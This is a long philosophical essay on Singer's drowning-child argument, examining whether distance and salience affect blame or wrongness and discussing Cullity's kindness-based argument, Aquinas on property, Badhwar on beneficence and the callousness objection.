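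But you also learn about the children more directly in the first case. According to the 2025–26 lecture *Singer vs Kamm on Distance*, Nagel and Waldmann found that distance stopped mattering to people when the information was equally direct. In another of their experiments, a thief is about to rob a man called Victor, and two acquaintances, one near him and one far away, could warn him. The nearer one has an advantage if he has to walk over to Victor, but not if he can only warn him by text message. When Nagel and Waldmann removed such advantages, people no longer thought that the nearer person had the stronger obligation.

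This fits Chappell and Yetter-Chappell's view fairly well, since a need is usually more salient when we learn about it directly. But Nagel and Waldmann asked about obligation, not blame, and people's answers still depended on directness. Perhaps participants were using "obligation" to express blame, as Chappell thinks people often do. If not, they disagree with him about what vividness can change. An experiment that asked about wrongness and blame separately would help show which. The lecture also points out that the factors that did affect people's judgments aren't clearly irrelevant to morality. That is true of a helper's chance of success, but it is harder to explain why seeing a child should create a stronger duty than knowing about the child for certain.

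Charities often assume that a single named victim will move people more than statistics do. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) reported in *Sympathy and callousness* that people gave more to identified victims. Students gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia, a hungry girl in Africa, but $1.16 after reading about millions of hungry people. People who were first told about this bias gave less to identified victims and no more to the others, so giving fell overall.

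Later researchers have failed to replicate the basic effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which failed. They estimated the effect at zero, precisely enough to rule out all but a tiny effect. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a related 2005 experiment with 2,003 Americans and also found no support for the effect. These failures are also a reason to be cautious about the study in which people gave 60 per cent more after drawing a recipient's number.

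They count less against Chappell and Yetter-Chappell, who were comparing a child in the water with people we only read about. Rokia is also someone we only read about, and naming her on a leaflet may not make her need much more salient. There is reasonable evidence that people respond more to victims in front of them, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to salience, and no one has run the experiment with a child in a real pond.

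### Noticing a need and being gripped by it

Sometimes a fundraiser stops you in the street, and you think about children dying of malaria for half a minute before saying no. Your refusal doesn't seem monstrous, even though you were attending to the children's need. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell reply that although you thought about the children, their need didn't grip you as a drowning child's would, so most of your concern stayed inactive.

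This is plausible, but another of their examples suggests that noticing makes some difference too. Tim, a white man, is waiting for a taxi near a black woman and her daughter. A taxi drives past them and stops for him, and he gets in, relieved. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell say that it reflects much worse on Tim if he notices the driver's racism and doesn't care than if he never notices it. The same should be true of giving. Someone who understands what the fundraiser is telling her and decides that lunch matters more is more blameworthy than someone who has never thought about it, though less blameworthy than the man at the pond.

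How salient something is also depends on the observer. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell imagine an alien who finds what it reads in magazines exactly as salient as what is in front of it. They think this alien would show as much ill will by ignoring a famine as by ignoring a drowning child. An alien who found distant suffering *more* salient would have to be more vicious to ignore the famine than to ignore the child. On their view, then, distance gives us an excuse only because humans find distant suffering less salient.

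A reader of Chappell's 2012 post asked whether someone who had trained herself not to be gripped by nearby suffering could blamelessly leave the child to drown. In *Singer's Pond and Quality of Will*, Chappell answered with the example of a Martian who finds distant needs more vivid, and said that the Martian might be blameless for neglecting the child. This is easier to accept about a Martian than about a neighbour. We would think something was badly wrong with a neighbour who told us that a drowning child hadn't really held her attention.

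The 2016 paper leaves room for that reaction. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell suggest that anyone with even minimal concern for others may have to find certain things salient to some degree, which leaves open which things and how salient. If it is a serious fault not to be gripped by a child drowning ten feet away, it may be a smaller fault never to be gripped by anything one reads about children dying of malaria. They find it plausible that we should try to become more sensitive to distant needs, but they are less sure that we should find them as salient as nearby ones, because we can usually do more about what is nearby. So a non-donor can partly excuse herself by saying that distant suffering doesn't grip her, but she may also have to explain why she hasn't tried to change that.

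### Strangers who meet

In *Fellow Strangers*, Hartford (2021) also holds that distance affects blame without affecting what we ought to do, but she doesn't rely only on salience. She argues that how much concern we owe people depends on our relationship with them, and that merely meeting a stranger creates a kind of relationship. We expect almost nothing from the billions of people we never meet, except that they don't harm us. But if you let a library door swing shut in the face of the person behind you, she can fairly resent being treated as if she weren't there when you knew she was, even if she doesn't much mind pushing the door.

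For the same reason, the drowned child's parents can resent the man on the bank in particular, while a mother in a distant country whose child has died of malaria has no such complaint against any one woman who bought a coat instead of donating.

Hartford uses a sequel to Unger's sedan case to show that such a relationship can change blame without changing what is right. In it, your vintage sedan breaks down on a dirt road. A man in a new SUV slows down, gives you a disdainful look and drives on. Later you get your car going and find him beside his smoking SUV, his leg bleeding badly. You smile broadly and drive past.

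The rude man is in no position to complain if you leave him, and you are less to blame than someone who abandoned an innocent stranger. But Hartford thinks it could still be plainly wrong to leave him, because he is bleeding and needs rescuing just as much as he would if he had been polite. The example suits her purpose very well because his rudeness explains why you feel less concern for him, and makes your attitude easier to forgive, without reducing his need for help.

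The number of bystanders has a similar effect. At a deserted crossroads, a driver who leaves the wounded man has to decide that her seats matter more than his leg. At a busy one, each driver can sincerely want someone to help him and hope that somebody else will. Hartford thinks each driver who leaves him there expresses less contempt, and that it would be unfair of him to resent only one of them. She can still agree with Singer that driving on isn't permissible just because other people are there.

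The non-donor is one of an enormous crowd, so she can use this excuse too. But it gets weaker the longer the crowd does nothing. If you pass the crossroads again an hour later and the man is still lying there, you can hardly keep hoping that someone else will stop. A non-donor who has read about the same preventable deaths for ten years knows that other people's donations haven't been enough.

### What everyone else does

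The philosopher Richard Arneson separates blame from wrongness to answer the complaint that Singer demands too much. In *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?* (2004), he says that you ought to save a drowning child even at considerable sacrifice and risk to yourself. But he holds that blame depends on whether a person had a "reasonable opportunity" to do the right thing. Hartford reports that Arneson thinks a society's accepted moral code exerts a "massive gravitational pull" on what its members judge and choose, which can reduce that opportunity. Morality might therefore require us to give a great deal, even though most people who fall short aren't much to blame.

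Suppose that in some country everyone gives a tenth of their income to prevent distant deaths, and employers deduct it unless a worker opts out. A woman who opts out seems much worse than someone in our society who has never set up a donation, even if they earn the same and the same number of people die. Unlike the non-donor, she has to act, and to go against what everyone around her thinks is right.

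Custom is only a partial excuse. We may blame an eighteenth-century slave owner less than we would blame someone who kept slaves today, because he grew up among people who thought it normal. But slavery was no less wrong then, and few of us would excuse him completely, because he could see what he was doing to other people and some of his contemporaries were telling him it was wrong.

Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), used the distinction in the opposite direction, for acts that are blameworthy but not wrong. He held that nobody has to do more than her fair share of the good that people ought to do together, even when others don't do theirs. Suppose that two strangers find two children drowning. One stranger pulls out a child, and the other walks away. Murphy's principle seems to imply that the first stranger has done his share and may leave the second child in the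 water. To soften this, Murphy said that someone who could easily do more but refuses may still be callous and deserve blame. He called this "blameworthy right-doing".

We can test whether an unwelcome verdict is really about blame by changing the person's attitude and keeping everything else the same. Suppose the first stranger isn't callous, and weeps for the second child, but stays on the bank because he sincerely believes he has done his share. We think better of him, but he should still go back in. So his callousness can't have been the only thing wrong with leaving the second child, and Murphy's explanation doesn't seem to work here.

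Even if Murphy is right, the non-donor can't use his principle to defend giving nothing. If everyone's fair share were £300 a year, she would be £300 short. His principle is useful to someone who has already given her share and wants to know whether she has to make up for what others haven't given.

### Tomas and his friends in Oslo

Hartford imagines a rich Norwegian called Tomas who retires to a mansion in South East Asia because his money will go further there, and imports his favourite delicacies from Europe. He plainly sees many people around him die of malnutrition and infections but never helps. When his old friends ask how he can bear it, he replies with annoyance that they don't help these people either, and that the only difference is that he lives nearby. He says that if Singer is right that distance doesn't matter, they are no better than he is.

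Hartford calls this the No Worse argument. Singer wanted people to feel that they owed distant strangers as much as nearby ones, but Tomas concludes that he owes nearby strangers as little as most people think they owe distant ones. Hartford replies that Tomas and his friends may be acting equally wrongly, but he is more to blame because he meets these people, sees how desperate they are, and still isn't moved to help.

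She seems right about Tomas, but his friends in Oslo have never faced the test he failed, so living there doesn't show that they care more than he does. If they had moved into his mansion, some might have been selling their furniture within a week to pay for medicine, while others might have got used to the view. If Tomas knows them well, he may be right about the second group.

His case also shows why avoiding blame shouldn't be our main aim. Tomas could become less blameworthy by moving back to Oslo, but his neighbours would be no better off.

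### Staying away from the pond

Some people avoid learning about distant suffering. A nurse might stop watching the news because she deals with dying patients all day and then can't sleep. That doesn't make her callous. But suppose a man gave £100 after watching a documentary about malaria, and now avoids such documentaries because he doesn't want to give again.

He resembles someone who knows that children often get into trouble in the pond on his way to work. He would feel compelled to save any child he saw, so he takes another road to protect his suits. When he sets out, there is no child in sight to arouse his concern. He may also care a good deal about children, which is why he avoids the pond.

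The simple version of the salience excuse gives the wrong result here. It implies that he is hardly blameworthy, because he has plenty of concern but little of it is active when he chooses his route. But he knows how he would respond if he saw a drowning child, and he is arranging his life to avoid seeing one. It seems right to blame him for that, even on days when nobody is drowning. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell can accept this, because they don't say that ignoring a salient need is the only way to show ill will. But a theory of blame then has to consider how people manage their attention, as well as how much they care and how much of that concern they feel.

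Hartford thinks people often avoid those in need through laziness or selfishness, but also out of fear. Anyone who gets involved may help badly and have to answer to the people she fails, while someone who stays away is "only abstractly in the wrong". Hartford cites Kevin Carter, who photographed a starving child with a vulture nearby during the 1993 famine in Sudan. His picture probably did more than anything else to draw the world's attention to the famine, but many people attacked him for not doing enough to help the child.

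Perhaps he should have done more. But most of his critics had done nothing for that child or any other in Sudan, and he had at least gone there. His one encounter with the child doesn't show that he cared less than they did. If blame depends on quality of will, we have no reason to ignore everything else a person has done.

### After reading Singer

Suppose a woman has just read Singer's paper, understands the argument and thinks it is sound, but buys the coat anyway. She can no longer say that the question never occurred to her, and although she can still say that none of her friends give, she now has a reason to think that they are all making a mistake. The pull Arneson describes still affects her, but she is aware of it and knows its direction.

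She still has the excuse of salience, because most people find a philosophical argument even less gripping than a charity's leaflet. Right after reading the paper, she is more to blame than before, but still much less than the man who watches the child drown. There is little reason to expect her to become less generous to people in front of her. The finding by Small and colleagues suggested that she might, but the replication failed.

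Suppose that one in every hundred appeals or news reports she sees over the years makes all her concern active. If these moments are independent, the chance that none of the next 500 reports will do this is only 0.7 per cent (0.99 to the power of 500). So by the time she has ignored 500 reports, she has almost certainly felt the full force of her concern at least once and still given nothing. The numbers are invented, but the excuse is clearly much better for one leaflet than for a lifetime of them. On the evening when a film about malaria makes her cry, she could set up a monthly donation in five minutes.

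All these excuses concern blame, and someone needs an excuse only if she has done something wrong. If the woman says we shouldn't blame her because distant suffering doesn't grip her, she hasn't given a reason to think she was free to keep her money, though she might have one. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell don't try to prove that we ought to give, and their explanation in terms of salience is compatible with many views about how much we should give, including views that reject one of Singer's premises.

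The claim that not giving is *as wrong* as leaving the child is also harder to accept about some people than about others. One commenter on *Singer's Pond and Quality of Will* imagined a woman who already gives away 90 per cent of her disposable income. Leaving a child to drown would be impermissible for her, but it is hard to believe that not giving slightly more would be equally impermissible. Chappell suspected that the commenter was using "impermissible" to express blame. That may be part of it, but many people will think that the woman has done enough and needs no excuse for keeping the rest. The woman with the new coat can't claim to have done enough, because she has given nothing.

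## Would a kind and just person give to distant strangers?

Cullity (1994), in *International Aid and the Scope of Kindness*, argued that a kind person could not know about children dying of malaria, buy a coat she doesn't need, and give nothing. If so, a non-donor can't defend herself by saying she is kind. Cullity reached Singer's conclusion from the virtues of kindness and justice, whereas Slote used the virtue of empathy to argue that our duties to distant people are weaker.

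Cullity agreed with Singer that it is wrong not to give, but thought Singer hadn't shown it. Singer relied on our reaction to the child drowning in the pond, yet most people find it about equally obvious that a starving child overseas is a different case. If we test moral principles by such reactions, we should choose one that covers only emergencies in front of us. Cullity therefore wanted premises that people already accept when they call anyone kind or just, whatever moral theory they hold.

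### Seven steps

In slightly simpler words, his argument goes like this:

1. If someone knows that other people's lives are in danger and doesn't take the steps open to her to save them, that is unkind and unjust, unless there is a countervailing consideration.
2. When affluent people donate to aid agencies, they help to save lives.
3. So it is unkind and unjust of an affluent person not to donate, unless there is a countervailing consideration.
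4. The fact that the danger isn't right in front of her is not a countervailing consideration.
5. There is no other countervailing consideration.
6. So it is unkind and unjust of an affluent person not to donate.
7. So it is wrong.

Cullity defended only steps 1 and 4 at length. He accepted that the argument fails if aid agencies don't save lives, or if one person's gift only lets a feeding centre give each person slightly more food. It would also fail if, for example, governments alone were responsible for helping the destitute. The argument also has a small gap, because step 1 is about people who know of the danger and step 3 is about every affluent person. It doesn't apply to people who have never heard that they could help, but few people in rich countries are in that position.

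### What can justify a refusal

If you asked a woman why she had pulled the child out of the pond, she would probably say that he was drowning and she could reach him. Cullity thinks a decent person's whole reason can be that a life is in danger and this act would save it. A follower of Kant might add that it was her duty, but someone who doesn't think of duty lacks nothing morally. She cares about saving the child's life for its own sake. Kindness, according to Cullity, is this sort of concern for other people's welfare, and unkindness is an unjustified lack of concern. A man who helps others only to get into heaven isn't kind by this definition, but he isn't unkind either, because he wants them to get help.

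A consideration is countervailing if the two facts would be reason enough without it but aren't enough with it. A decent person needn't think about such considerations when they are absent. When Cullity walked into his study one evening, the absence of masked gunmen inside wasn't part of his reason for going in.

Some considerations *outweigh* the reason to help. If a woman would probably die trying to rescue a man from a flooded river, his need counts as much as the child's did, but she has a stronger reason to stay on the bank. She can care about him while caring more about her own life.

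Other considerations *annul*, or cancel, the reason to help. Suppose a torturer is tired after a day's work and someone offers to massage his limbs. The offer may come from a simple-minded concern for his welfare, but it isn't kind, because nobody who cared about his victims would make it. A kind person would count the relief a massage would give him as a reason against offering it, not as a small reason in favor that is outweighed by a bigger one.

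In both cases we can explain how a person could refuse to help and still be kind. Cullity says distance offers no such explanation. It doesn't cancel the reason to help, since a child overseas deserves as much concern as a child in a pond and loses as much by dying. It doesn't outweigh the reason either, because it doesn't add to what the non-donor would give up by helping, which is still only a coat.

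Distance often goes along with a good reason not to act, such as that other people are already helping, but it isn't a good reason when too few of them are. A doctor on one hospital ward leaves the patients on the next ward to the doctors there, and nobody thinks her unkind, because those patients already have doctors. If she learned that none had come to work, she would have to go and help, or at least telephone someone.

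### The comparison with race

One objection is that people don't ordinarily call non-donors unkind. Cullity took this seriously because he was trying to persuade a group he called Practical Ethicists, including the British philosopher Bernard Williams. They deny that any moral theory can give us good reason to change our ethical practice. In practice, we treat emergencies in front of us differently from distant ones, so they could say that Cullity has given "unkind" a wider meaning than it has.

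He answered by comparing distance with race. Slaveholders who thought about morality at all could see that it would be unkind and unjust to enslave people of their own race. They thought it was acceptable to enslave black people because they held false beliefs about the nature or purpose of different races. Without those beliefs, they would have had no grounds for thinking that slavery harmed a black person less or treated him more fairly. A critic could show this using the slaveholders' own ideas of kindness and justice, without a new moral theory.

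Cullity then imagined a harder case, a society of bigots who don't rely on any such beliefs. They say that people owe kindness only to their own race, as we might say that people owe family loyalty only to their own family. But when one of them pulls a white child out of a pond, he does it because the child is drowning and he can help. He mentions race only to explain why he left a black child in the water. He is using race as a countervailing consideration, so he has to explain how refusing to help because of race is compatible with concern for other people's welfare. He can't do this by pointing out that all his neighbours talk the same way, and neither can a non-donor who cites distance.

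Cullity also suggested two reasons why we talk as we do. A morality that covers only what is in front of us is easier to live up to. And for most of history hardly anyone could help destitute people in other countries, so our moral tradition developed when it wasn't wrong to leave them without help.

Readers may resent a comparison with slaveholders, who did terrible things to the people they enslaved, while the non-donor has only failed to help. But Cullity needs it only to show that ordinary usage can't settle whether a distinction matters. It doesn't prove that distance is as irrelevant as race, since some distinctions between people do matter. A mother may put her own daughter first because she has an extra reason to help her, but other children's needs still count. Cullity says that a person whose kindness stopped at the family would have the loyalty of a Mafioso. If Hartford is right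 that merely meeting a stranger creates a relationship, the passer-by may also have an extra reason to save the child in front of him, but that wouldn't make a coat more important than a life somewhere else.

Cullity agreed that a person who ignores a drowning child shows deeper indifference than a non-donor does. He concluded that not giving "may not be as wrong" but is wrong in the same way. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell later used much the same point about psychology to explain a difference in blame. Cullity could use it to explain a difference in wrongness because he counts a person's motivation as part of what she does. This puts his view closer to partial dependence than theirs.

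### An unkind act, motive or person?

A kind aunt who snaps at her nephew after a sleepless night has acted unkindly, but she is still a kind person. So if step 6 is about acts, the non-donor can't refute it by listing everything she has done for her friends.

But Cullity defined unkindness as an absence of concern, which makes it sound like a fact about her motives. In step 1 he infers this absence from her refusal to help, provided that she knows about the danger, could easily help and has no countervailing consideration. This inference is sometimes mistaken, as with the man who cares about the child but is too frightened of the water to go in.

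Some people who don't give also care about distant strangers. One woman may be spending all her spare money on a nurse for her mother, which gives her a reason not to donate it. Another may have read a book that convinced her that aid agencies do more harm than good. If the book is wrong, her mistake is about step 2 and needn't show a lack of concern, though we might wonder why she hasn't looked for another way to help. A third may have cried at a film about malaria, decided to set up a donation, and then put it off for months.

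She is the hardest of the three for Cullity. He can reply that by "concern" he means a disposition to act for certain reasons, not just a feeling. A man who says he loves his dog but never feeds it isn't concerned about it in this sense. This is a good reply when someone has been meaning to donate for ten years, but it is unfair if she has only been meaning to for a few months.

Cullity also has to say how much concern is enough. He allowed that a person can be genuinely concerned about someone else and still more concerned about her own life. But a person who is mildly concerned about a stranger and more concerned about a coat has some concern, but too little. Koltonski, in *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*, quotes a later passage in which Cullity does ask whether a person is "insufficiently concerned" to help. The pond case sets a minimum, since a kind person must care enough about a stranger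 to give up a coat to save his life.

The argument therefore works best if calling an act "unkind" means that a person who cared enough, and acted on that care, would not do it. This reading covers the frightened man and the woman who keeps putting off her donation. It is also close to Hursthouse's view that the right act is what a virtuous person would characteristically do. But it makes the non-donor's actual feelings irrelevant to whether step 6 is true. Her refusal is unkind because people will die and she could help at little cost, which are the facts Singer started from.

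### From unkind to wrong

Step 7 is open to doubt because people often think an unkind act is permissible, as with the woman who won't lend one of her forty umbrellas. But if her neighbour were having a severe allergic reaction and needed the woman's spare adrenaline injector, hardly anyone would say she was free to refuse. Cullity can therefore restrict the step to refusals to help someone in danger of death when helping would require little sacrifice. Terrance Tomkow would still reject it, since he denies there is any duty to rescue. Cullity just assumes that unkindness and injustice are wrong, and says there may be no deeper reason why they are.

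He probably added injustice because "unjust" is a more serious charge than "unkind". He thinks someone who prefers her own convenience to another person's life is unjust because she gives her own interests an unreasonable priority. But we usually accuse people of injustice when they keep or take something that others have a claim to, and the non-donor is spending her own money. Showing that someone else has a claim to that money would strengthen the charge.

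### Whose money is it?

Bierson and Sigourney (2023), in *Famine, Affluence, and Aquinas*, argue for such a claim. Suppose your child is dying, and the only dose of the medicine she needs is on a shelf in Grushenka's house. Grushenka doesn't need it but likes looking at it, and won't give or sell it to you. They assume you may take it while she is out. But if the only dose belongs to Nikolay, whose own child has the same disease, you may not take it, even though you would be allowed to give it to your child rather than his if it were yours.

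Bierson and Sigourney use another case to test whether stealing and letting Nikolay's child die might each be permissible, but not both together. You own the only dose, but your child is allergic to it and can't take it without an antihistamine. Only Grushenka has one, which she keeps for her collection. If you take it and save your child, you have taken someone's property and Nikolay's child will die, yet this seems permissible. They conclude that whether you may take something depends on whether its owner needs it. They defend the view of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, that taking what you desperately need from someone who doesn't need it isn't theft, because your need makes it yours.

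This view is about property and doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Bierson and Sigourney say it has radical implications for the rich. If necessities belong first to the people who need them, they have a claim on the money the rich don't need. Aquinas quoted Ambrose, a fourth-century bishop: "it is the bread of the hungry which you hold back". On this view, the non-donor is keeping something that is more truly someone else's. Her kindness doesn't excuse her, just as kindness wouldn't excuse a man who kept a wallet he found. Bierson and Sigourney don't claim to have proved this, and they admit that another theory of property might explain why a desperate person may take what he needs without implying that the rich must give.

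Their conclusion is close to Singer's, but they limit the duty differently. Justice requires people to give up their surplus, but not what they need, and sacrifices such as moving to a better-paid job or donating a kidney are also a matter of charity. If nobody were desperately poor any more, a rich man who refused to buy better homes for families in crowded flats might be ungenerous, but he wouldn't be stealing from them. Singer treats all of these as duties of the same kind.

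But the cases have a less radical explanation. A person's right to a thing may be weaker when she doesn't need it, so that Grushenka's right gives way to a dying child's need but Nikolay's right does not. This would explain why you ought to pay Grushenka for the medicine afterwards, which would be odd if it had been yours all along. On this account, the non-donor's money is her own and she isn't stealing from anyone. But unless there is no duty to rescue at all, Grushenka would still do wrong if she left the medicine on the shelf while the child died, and being fond of children wouldn't excuse her.

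### How much would a kind person give?

Suppose a kind woman gives £4,000 and prevents one death. The next person needs her help just as much, so it is hard to see how having helped the first could justify refusing him. Cullity raised this problem at the end of his 1994 paper and left it unsolved.

How much she must give depends heavily on whether we count her sacrifices one at a time or all together. Suppose she has savings of £100,000, it costs £4,000 to prevent a death, and she may refuse whenever helping would take at least a tenth of what she has. If we consider each gift separately, she must make 15 gifts, totalling £60,000, before the next £4,000 would be a tenth of her remaining £40,000. If we instead cap her total sacrifice at a tenth of her original savings, she may stop after two gifts.

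Cullity returned to this in his 2004 book, *The Moral Demands of Affluence*. Brand-Ballard explains in a review that Cullity first makes a strong case for counting the gifts separately. Cullity calls the result the Extreme Demand, then argues that it undermines itself.

Koltonski gives the example of a musion on her way to an audition who has no money for the subway, when you could easily pay her fare. Cullity thinks kindness can require this sort of help as well as rescues. But someone's interest in having something can't be a good reason to require you to help her get it if it would be wrong for her to have it. When a gangster's gun jams, for example, his wish to fire it gives you no duty to fix it. So if you have a duty to help the musician for the sake of her career, her career can't be wrong. The Extreme Demand implies that it is wrong, because she could be devoting her life to people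 in much greater need. Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, calls this an argument from the presuppositions of beneficence, because when we recognise duties to help people live ordinary lives, we assume that it isn't wrong to live one.

He therefore allows people to stay reasonably engaged in their friendships, projects and other things that make life worth living. He imagines meeting dying people everywhere he goes, each of whom he could easily save. He finds it more plausible that he could save lives in the mornings and have a life of his own in the afternoons than that he must save lives all day. That is still a lot to ask, and Brand-Ballard reports that Cullity thinks we must do more than most of us do now.

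In the blog post *Helping Wrongdoers* (2010), Richard Chappell objected that we should sometimes help people do the second-best thing. Suppose the musician ought to become an aid worker but never will, and without the fare she will go home. You should still pay it, since a musical career is better than nothing. So your duty to pay doesn't show that her career is permissible. Cullity replied that in other cases we have to help someone become a musician *rather than* an aid worker, and that these support his conclusion. Chappell answered that it is at least as plausible that we have no such duty. Chappell seems right about the fare, and it is hard to think of a convincing case of the kind Cullity describes. If a friend were choosing between working for an orchestra and working for a vaccination programme, it wouldn't be unkind to encourage her to choose the vaccination programme.

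Koltonski also rejects Cullity's argument but agrees that people are entitled to lives of their own. He thinks they can have this entitlement and still have a duty to help others that keeps them from living such lives. In that case, the institutions that leave so many people in desperate need also wrong the people who have to help them.

Cullity may be right that there is a limit even if his argument for it fails. But his limit is a better defense of the musician's career than of the non-donor's coat. In his reply to Chappell, he said that we needn't help someone live in luxury when she could have an equally fulfilling life without it. So by his test, we can't appeal to a duty to help people get such luxuries to show that they are permissible.

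### A beneficent person who never donates

The philosopher Neera Badhwar's description of virtue in *International Aid* (2006) fits the non-donor much better. Badhwar describes a beneficent person as someone who wishes others well for their own sake and willingly helps when the sacrifice isn't very great. Such a person would save the drowning child. She also holds doors open, gives directions to people who are lost, and sometimes goes out of her way for a neighbour or a student, but on Badhwar's account she need never give anything to an aid agency.

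Badhwar's main reason is that poverty, unlike an emergency, doesn't end. She thinks that if we met drowning children every time we went out, we would save a few each year and otherwise get on with our lives. She says people in India who live among the destitute have much the same attitude. But people can get used to things they ought not to accept, and even in her example we would save a few children. Someone who never saved any because there would be more tomorrow would hardly be beneficent.

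She also points out that many causes are as worthy as poverty relief, including helping political prisoners and preventing suicide. That is a good reply to anyone who says we must all give to the same charities, but the non-donor supports none of these causes. Badhwar adds that if most people stopped buying expensive clothes, the workers who make them would lose their jobs. But people also earn a living making mosquito nets, so she would have to show that moving the money from coats to nets does more harm than good.

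She spends most of her paper attacking the much stronger claim that we should give away everything we don't need, which she thinks would make happiness impossible for most people. She is more cautious about someone who gives nothing. She says that if a truly beneficent person has money to spare after investing in her work, enjoying what she has and saving for her family, she will want to use it to help on a larger scale. Failing to do so may show greed or stinginess, depending on her resources. By that standard, a rich woman who buys a seventh coat and leaves it in the wardrobe has a vice, however kind she is to her neighbours.

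Badhwar would probably say that a woman of modest means who buys one coat and loves wearing it does nothing wrong. On this view, she may buy it because enjoyment is an important part of a good life and nobody has to give to aid agencies. These reasons don't depend on her character, so if Badhwar is right, a callous woman with the same income and the same pleasure in clothes is also permitted to buy the coat.

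## How should we judge people who do good coldly or for show?

If kind people can fail to do what they ought, then people with cold or vain motives can presumably do what they ought. A man who leaves one stranger to die to save ten others may seem heartless, and a property developer who buys thousands of mosquito nets to get his name in the newspaper may seem vain. If an act can't be right without a good motive, the developer doesn't act rightly in buying the nets, however many lives he saves, and the first man's coldness may be enough to condemn him.

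### Ten lives for one

Hartford describes someone who passes a drowning stranger while rushing to a meeting. If he arrives on time, he will earn $1,000, which he will immediately use to save ten lives in another country. He doesn't stop. In reality, $1,000 is far too little to save ten lives. At £4,000 a life, it would cost £40,000, though some people do earn that much from a meeting.

Most people find it repellent to leave one child to drown in order to prevent ten other deaths, yet Singer's strong principle seems to require it, because ten deaths are so much worse than one. Philosophers call this the callousness objection. In *The callousness objection*, Mogensen (2019) grants that leaving the child in the pond for such a reason seems "morally horrendous", and that reasoning very like Singer's appears to demand it.

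Markoč (2020), in *Draining the pond*, concludes that Singer's argument is self-defeating. Singer uses the pond to persuade us of his principle, but anyone who followed the principle would leave the child there whenever that would save more children elsewhere. Markoč thinks Singer could still defend a duty to aid the poor by starting from consequentialism, the view that we should do whatever makes things go best, but not by starting from what everyone already believes about the pond.

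This is a difficulty for the strong principle, but the principle doesn't flatly contradict the judgment about the pond. It can be true both that you ought to ruin your shoes to save a child and that you ought to leave the child if ten others would otherwise die. The two conflict at an ordinary pond only if the price of the shoes would save more than one life, and at £4,000 a life very few shoes would. The conflict is harder to avoid for a man in a £10,000 suit, which could pay to save two lives, at least if he would really sell the suit and give the money away.

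The wording of Singer's strong principle also offers a defence, because the principle never requires us to do something wrong in itself. If abandoning a person drowning in front of you is wrong in itself, the man must miss his meeting. Singer would probably not welcome this defence, because it gives some weight to nearness.

The weak principle never requires anyone to leave the child, because a child's life is morally significant and the principle doesn't require us to sacrifice anything that is. Nor does it require the man to save the child, since he would be giving up ten other lives. So it doesn't settle what he should do, though it does settle whether someone should buy a coat she doesn't need.

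### What if he hates doing it?

According to Hartford, Markoč calls leaving the child for the sake of the distant lives "gravely morally wrong", and briefly considers the reply that it might be callous and blameworthy but still right. Hartford takes up that reply. She suspects that we imagine the man as a sort of algorithm, trying to save the most lives without feeling anything for the people involved. So she replaces him with someone who is horrified by the choice and desperately wants to save everyone. He feels compelled to help the child in the water but is also moved by the ten people he can't see, and he goes to the meeting in torment.

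His decision is the same as the cold man's, but Hartford thinks we are no longer so sure that it is gravely wrong. If she is right, part of what repelled us was the cold man's character. She adds that the ten distant people never become quite real to us, and that we keep doubting whether the money will reach them even after a philosopher has told us it will.

We surely think better of the man who is anguished on his way to the meeting, but it is less clear that we think better of his choice. A father who weeps as he hurries past the pond to his daughter's concert also seems less dreadful than one who whistles, but he still ought to stop. Anguish shows that a person cares, which matters to blame if blame depends on quality of will. So our sympathy for the anguished man is only weak evidence that it is permissible for him to go.

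We could instead keep the man cold and move the ten people close to him. Suppose ten children are drowning in a second pond fifty yards away, and he can reach only one pond in time. He counts the children in each pond, feels nothing and runs to the ten. We wouldn't want him as a friend, but hardly anyone would tell him to turn back. His coldness therefore doesn't make it wrong to save ten people instead of one. If going to the meeting is wrong, it must be because of some difference between that case and the two ponds.

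Some of the difference comes from ordinary doubt. The client may cancel, or the charity may already have all the money it can use this year, and then the child will have drowned for nothing. If we assume that the ten will certainly live, some people will decide that the anguished man is right after all. Others will still say that he must save the child, and they can't be objecting to his feelings, because he has all the right ones.

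Mogensen tries to do justice to both sides. He wants to keep the thought that our obligation to donate to effective life-saving charities is as strong as our obligation to the child in the pond, and also the thought that we shouldn't let the child drown even to save more people by donating. These can sound incompatible, but two duties may demand equal sacrifices even though one of them comes first when we can't fulfil both. A lifeguard who sees a swimmer in trouble at her own beach must give up her lunch to save him. If the next beach has no lifeguard, she must give up just as much for a swimmer there. But if both get into trouble at once, she should probably go to her own. (It is harder to say what she should do if there are ten at the next beach.)

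If something like this is true of the pond, the child in front of us takes priority over distant children, and distant children still take priority over a coat. The callousness objection would then limit how a donor may raise money, but it would not excuse anyone from giving.

### Walking past the soup kitchen

Hartford asks whether telling someone who is begging you for food how much you give to charity is any kind of answer. Chappell thinks that giving to charity instead can be the right thing to do, even if this is the wrong thing to say. He considers a woman who passes a local soup kitchen or homeless shelter on her way to donate to a charity abroad that does more good with each pound. He thinks she shows a neglected virtue he calls *abstract benevolence*, the disposition to put general reasons, which concern people everywhere, ahead of our natural urge to deal with the most salient need,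 when this is necessary to meet more pressing needs.

Only imperfect people need this virtue, because they have to act against their strongest sympathies to help the greater number. Chappell supposes that someone with ideal compassion would feel the needs of distant people as strongly as those of people nearby, and so wouldn't face this struggle. Nobody would call such a person callous for helping the greater number, just as nobody calls a rescuer callous for saving the larger of two groups in front of him.

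A donor could *redirect* her sympathy, so that the people in the queue for soup no longer move her, or *override* it, feeling the pull and acting against it. Chappell prefers overriding it, because that better reflects what is at stake. It would be bizarre to feel torn between two £20 notes, since either will buy the same things, but people aren't interchangeable like that. If you can save only one of two strangers, you should want to save each of them, and so feel torn. Similarly, the greater need abroad outweighs the need at the shelter but doesn't cancel it. On this view, a donor who walks past the queue feeling nothing has a flaw in her character, even if she does as much good as anyone could.

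So Chappell can say what is wrong with the cold man without saying the man chose wrongly. This doesn't mean he would tell the man to go to the meeting. He argues only that when our aim is to help people, we should help as much as we can wherever they are, and he leaves room for other duties that come first.

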